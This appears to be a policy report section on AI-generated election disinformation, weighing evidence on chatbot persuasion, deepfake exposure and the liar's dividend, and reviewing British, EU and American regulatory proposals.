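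AI conversations require people to take part. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys. A voter scrolling through a feed can watch a fake video in seconds, but Carl Miller's scenario of 10,000 simultaneous friendly chats only works if thousands of strangers keep replying. Suspicion may also make the conversations less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues report that merely labelling a message as AI-made has not had this effect.

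Voters increasingly start such conversations themselves. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news and information. *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a British poll for the think tank Demos in which one in five had used an AI service to find out about the May 2026 elections. The surveys used different questions, so they do not measure a trend precisely.

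Demos also tested AI services for a day before the Scottish election and found factual errors in more than a third of their answers. ChatGPT gave a polling date that was wrong by over two months, which could have led a voter who relied on it to miss the election.

### Whether fakes make people doubt genuine content

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) provide the best evidence on the liar's dividend in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by different possible responses from the politician. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a summary of the research, that a politician who falsely called the story fake kept more support than one who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked on voters of different parties.

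Politicians who falsely called a real scandal fake benefited when the scandal was reported in writing, but mostly not when there was video of it. Fact-checking could also cancel the benefit, and the false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media. The article reporting these experiments appeared in February 2024, and convincing fake video has become much easier to make since then. Real video may therefore be less effective against such claims now, but the experiments would have to be repeated to confirm this.

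A case from Sudan shows that the tactic can fail even with an audio recording. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that opponents had used AI to fake a recording of him and another man. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared reactions to Ardol's post with reactions to a post containing an actual deepfake, and found that people trusted Ardol's post less and were more uncertain about it. Some told him that he was too unimportant to fake. But people who reply to a politician online do not represent the public as a whole, and one case cannot show how often such denials succeed.

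Warnings about deepfakes might also make people doubt things that are true. The experts at the Government Office for Science roundtable thought public awareness of deepfakes can cause confusion and lower trust in institutions, especially the media and government. They cited a study in which people were less satisfied with democracy if they believed misinformation had influenced others more than themselves. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told MPs in May 2026 that users commenting on political posts often asked how they could know what was real, even after someone had debunked a fake.

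None of this isolates the effect of a warning, and people may have been too suspicious before they were warned. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies from 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. Warnings could add to that scepticism, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to them or to AI.

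### What voters remember seeing

In the Demos poll, 30 per cent of respondents said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician in the run-up to the May 2026 elections. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes the poll as an online survey of 2,005 British adults between 30 April and 6 May, weighted to represent the population. Scaled up, the result suggests that about 16.5 million people had seen such an item. Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that Demos called the situation a "democratic emergency".

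The figure reflects what people believe they saw. People fooled by a convincing deepfake will say they have not seen one, while others will report a genuine clip that they wrongly took for AI. Another 39 per cent did not know whether they had seen a deepfake, and 43 per cent were not confident in their ability to spot one, compared with 38 per cent who were.

The question was also broad enough to include openly labelled AI images and jokes. The person respondents most often named as the subject was Donald Trump, who was not standing in any British election.

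Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. About a quarter of voters reported seeing or hearing a deepfake during the 2024 British general election campaign, according to Eichler (2026). But in research that Stockwell described to MPs, only about 6 per cent could recall a specific political deepfake. The difference between that 6 per cent and the 30 per cent from 2026 is therefore not evidence that exposure grew fivefold.

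Britain's Electoral Commission analysed 900,000 posts in a pilot project during the 2026 elections and found ten that raised concern, Stockwell told the committee. This result and the poll's could both be right, because the Commission was looking for fakes that could damage the election process, a much narrower category than the one in the poll, and a single post can reach millions of people.

The poll also does not measure influence. Of those who had seen political deepfakes, 56 per cent said the content showed its subject in a negative light, but a viewer who recognises an attack as fake may ignore it or even sympathise with the target. Opinium finished its interviews the day before the vote on 7 May. An experiment able to detect a one-point shift would need almost forty times as many people.

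## Policy responses proposed by Wilkinson and others

Isabella Wilkinson has no known proposals that deal specifically with elections. Her policy recommendations, in the March 2026 paper she wrote with three colleagues, cover AI crises of every kind. Some would help officials respond to a convincing fake released just before a vote, but the recommendations would do less to counter a gradual loss of trust. Other British organisations have proposed measures that do not depend on a crisis.

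### Why binding rules may need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of global AI rules on incentives rather than a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it gains little from a treaty. China will not accept checks that give outsiders access to its confidential models. Most other countries are trying to secure access to the technology, and regulators have too little money and expertise to test what companies tell them. Rapid progress may therefore become possible only when governments and companies stand to lose more from inaction than from cooperation.

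A crisis can suddenly draw attention to a harm and, for a short time, weaken those who would normally block a response. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. They could do this partly because central banks and finance ministries already existed, and partly because all the major economies were suffering at once. COVID-19 was also a global emergency, but it produced few lasting international institutions. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other, and expertise became a partisan issue.

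The authors conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and affects all major powers equally, people accept the authority of the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. This conclusion rests mainly on three case studies (the third is the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017), so the conditions are plausible lessons rather than tested laws. The authors call their approach "second-best" and say that a crisis guarantees nothing.

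### Preparations that would help during an election

Wilkinson and others want officials to work out in advance how they would explain an AI crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. They recommend rehearsing responses to invented crises and setting up joint investigations, so that several countries can name a culprit together.

Rehearsing would be useful for elections, when officials may have only hours to respond. Joint investigations are probably too slow, but officials can say a recording is fake before they know who made it. They also need a way to reach voters. In Slovakia in 2023, officials would have needed an exception to the pre-election silence law to issue a prepared statement.

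Because companies hold most of the information about how their AI systems behave and fail, one proposal is for them to set up emergency channels with governments and with each other. Ireland's Electoral Commission had such channels with the platforms when the fake withdrawal video appeared in 2025. This offers some support for the idea, although nobody knows how much further the video would have spread without them.

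The paper also proposes giving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in crises. Governments would prepare emergency powers with defined triggers, including powers to demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers. The limits would need to be stricter during an election, because the ministers using the powers would often be candidates. An independent electoral commission would be a safer choice to make such decisions, and it would know more about election law than a safety institute.

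The authors suggest that companies agree on who does what in a crisis, perhaps building on loose coalitions such as the AI Elections Accord. They admit that conditions are "highly unfavourable" for this and recommend presenting any such framework as apolitical. That would be hard during a campaign, when removing a fake usually helps one candidate.

### Whether an election could provide the crisis

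A forged statement on polling day would be sudden and visible, but it would meet few of the paper's four conditions. Its effect on the result would be hard to prove. It would harm only one country, and a rival might welcome the outcome. The authority of disinformation experts is also disputed, as the lawsuits, harassment and funding cuts described by Chatham House (2024) show. The paper's coup scenario would cause undeniable harm, but still to only one country.

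Romania's annulment of its election in December 2024 is the closest real example. Less than two weeks later, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under an existing law. This supports the authors' view that crises prompt existing institutions to act. But no binding global rules followed, and the authors still described a deadlock fifteen months later.

They had suggested that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance could host informal talks on draft agreements that would be ready for use in a crisis. All 193 member states attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. *Why We Should All Be Worried About AI in Elections* (Poggiali and Itodo, 2026) says the states paid little attention to elections.

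A slow loss of trust is a harder case for the argument, since it may never produce a visible failure. The paper partly addresses this by describing how slow-moving stresses can combine with a sudden trigger, so a long decline might still end in a crisis. It also treats low trust as a reason responses fail, citing public resistance to emergency measures during COVID-19, and calls for resources to improve public resilience and trust.

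AI falsehoods seem to make other emergencies worse. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* summarises an Alan Turing Institute report on crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which deepfakes, bot networks or corrupted training data played a significant role.

This makes trust important to the authors' plan, but it does not show that losing trust would lead to new rules. They cite climate change as a harm that has so far produced only inadequate commitments, and accept that AI governance could go the same way. But their argument concerns binding global rules. A country can change its own election law without an agreement between the United States and China, and the authors accept that limited cooperation is possible in narrow fields.

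### British proposals that do not wait for a crisis

*Lessons learned* (Stockwell, 2025) sets out the Alan Turing Institute's recommendations after the 2024 elections. The institute wants the government to review defamation, privacy and electoral law to deter people from making fakes. It also recommends common tests for deepfake detectors, a disinformation code of conduct from the communications regulator Ofcom, and fuller guidance for parties on using AI. Its proposed press guidance would cover reporting on viral fakes, which is sensible because news outlets helped to spread the Secret Service deepfake by debunking it.

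The threat of legal penalties might deter the members of the public who made most of Britain's viral fakes in 2024, but it has little effect on operators abroad. Governments have used sanctions against them. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reports that Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian cyber and disinformation actors in 2026, including a media outlet accused of interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia.

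The researchers also want compulsory school lessons, and materials for adults, on deepfakes and how to verify content. Stockwell notes that very few people have used the existing resources, which is a good reason to make lessons compulsory. But pupils are a small part of the future electorate, so the lessons would take many years to have an effect. Badly designed lessons could also make people doubt true news even more than they already do.

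The most valuable recommendation is probably to make platforms give trusted researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can tell how far a fake spread or whether a label, law or removal made a difference, though the data alone would not stop a fake.

Full Fact's *A system under strain* (June 2026) focuses more on who is in charge. In Britain, several institutions share responsibility for electoral integrity, online safety, platform accountability and crisis communication, and their duties overlap or are unclear. The charity found that no single body coordinates the response when false information spreads during an election. It proposes a statutory Information Resilience Unit, a national plan with set thresholds for escalating incidents, and regular stress tests with published findings.

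These ideas resemble the March paper's triggers, rehearsals and designated authorities, but Full Fact wants them in place before the next general election. It also pays more attention to harm that builds slowly, asking for long-term funding for media literacy and for platforms to make reliable information more prominent in high-risk periods. Someone would have to decide which information to make prominent, and Full Fact proposes clear criteria and public thresholds to limit this power.

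To support its case for reform, Full Fact cites a YouGov poll from March 2026 in which 80 per cent of British adults were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 27 per cent (about 22 per cent of all adults) said it had affected their likelihood of voting, but this effect is self-reported. The question covered all kinds of political misinformation, so the poll shows widespread concern but not how much of it is due to AI.

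The government has since adopted part of this agenda. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had recommended a national centre in March, and its chair, Emily Thornberry, called successive governments' approach "disjointed". Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) noted on 19 November that the centre's remit was still undefined. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) called the centre vital but urged Britain to make better use of its existing resources.

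A centre that deals only with hostile states would miss much of the problem. In IPIE's 2024 count, only a minority of incidents were known to come from foreign actors. Investigators often cannot tell at first whether a fake came from abroad, so the centre would need an agreed way to hand cases to other bodies. Full Fact's proposed unit would cover threats from any source.

A wider remit would also increase the risk to free expression. In *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (2026), Hurfurt objects that earlier British units accused newspapers of spreading disinformation and that the military monitored MPs. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security tried to set up a disinformation board in 2022 and abandoned it within months. Nina Jankowicz, who led that board, asks in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (2026) whether the British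 centre can survive a similar "censorship" backlash. A published remit that excludes lawful domestic opinion would answer some of Hurfurt's concern, but it would leave home-grown fakes to other bodies.

### Labels and provenance marks

A label shows viewers that AI made or altered an item. A provenance mark is a software-readable record of where a file came from and how it has changed. It can be data attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the image or sound. Attached data often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads a copy, and anyone running an open model can usually turn watermarking off. Wilkinson and colleagues include watermarking among the technologies that do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

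The evidence that labels protect voters is weak, since AI-made messages were just as persuasive with a label as without one. A label may still help people judge whether an event really happened. But most AI campaign videos in the 2026 American midterms had no label, and when only honest makers label their work, viewers may mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

Labels also do not carry over when a claim is repeated in another form. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, which was linked to Russia. A watermark on the video would not have appeared in a chatbot's written answer.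 Full Fact's proposal that AI systems show their sources and their uncertainty is better suited to this problem.

Provenance marks may be more useful for proving that something is genuine. The Turing researchers want the government to embed them automatically in its own content, so that voters could check whether an official announcement was real. Provenance marks could also limit the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it harder to dismiss a recording as fake if its origin had been verified. They would not help with a secret recording made on an ordinary phone, and a mark that identified who made a recording could endanger a whistleblower.

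The EU has the broadest legal requirements. Its AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter rules for satire and art. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving companies more time to mark content from existing systems. British law requires digital campaign material to show who is responsible for it, but not whether it was made with AI. In the United States, disclosure rules for political deepfakes come mainly from the states and differ widely. Disclosure rules restrict speech less than bans do, but a long compulsory notice can still make short satire less effective.

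### Duties on platforms

Platform duties apply to the companies that distribute content, so they can work even when nobody knows who made a fake. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act was already in force when the coordinated TikTok campaign promoted Călin Georgescu in Romania. The duty did not prevent this, the most serious European case, but it gave the Commission a legal basis to investigate. The threat of a large fine may also encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. Rules on data access and on how platforms recommend content carry less of this risk than rules that press platforms to delete particular statements.

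Britain's Online Safety Act is narrower than the EU's rules. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including foreign interference, but imposes no general duty to reduce lawful falsehoods aimed at adults. Full Fact wants Parliament to add duties like the EU's, and wants ministers to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to open platform data to independent researchers, including accredited fact-checkers such as itself. American federal law imposes no comparable duty, and a provision known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post.

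Strong rules may also be applied unevenly. CIVICUS found that platforms moderated deepfakes inconsistently, particularly in countries where English is not the main language, and gave Ecuador and Namibia as examples.

### Laws against election deepfakes

Britain has no offence specific to election deepfakes. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are made to affect an election's result. This could cover a fake recording of a candidate abusing a voter, but not a video giving the wrong polling date. The Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a knowingly false message, but only if the sender intends to cause psychological or physical harm, and misleading a voter would not normally count as such harm.

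In 2025 the Speaker's Conference on the security of MPs, candidates and elections asked the government to review electoral law to address disinformation that fuels abuse, according to a briefing by the charity Full Fact. In June 2026 Full Fact was still asking for rules on deepfakes in the Representation of the People Bill.

The EU relies on disclosure rules and duties on platforms. It has no general ban on election deepfakes and leaves criminal law largely to its member states. More than half of American states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Some require a disclaimer, while others ban deceptive fakes for a set period before a vote.

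Bans raise the hardest free expression problems, because officials or judges must distinguish deception from satire during a campaign. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes. The first was struck down because its limits on distributing deceptive fakes violated the constitutional protection of free speech, and the second because its requirement that platforms block or label them conflicted with Section 230. One of the plaintiffs had made the parody video of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk reposted in 2024. A narrow ban on false information about when or how to vote would be easier to defend, because such information is easy to check and has little political value.

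Lancaster University's *Election Interference* (2025) argues that state influence operations using AI-generated disinformation are generally unlawful because they break the international rule against intervening in another country's affairs, while operations that release true information are not. Other lawyers doubt that disinformation breaks the rule, since it usually requires coercion and a deceived voter still chooses freely. Even if Lancaster's reading is right, a victim state must identify the attacker and find a way to penalize it.

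Punishment also comes too late to protect the affected vote. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024, American regulators confirmed within weeks that existing limits on automated calls covered AI-made voices. They fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million that September, eight months after the primary. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.
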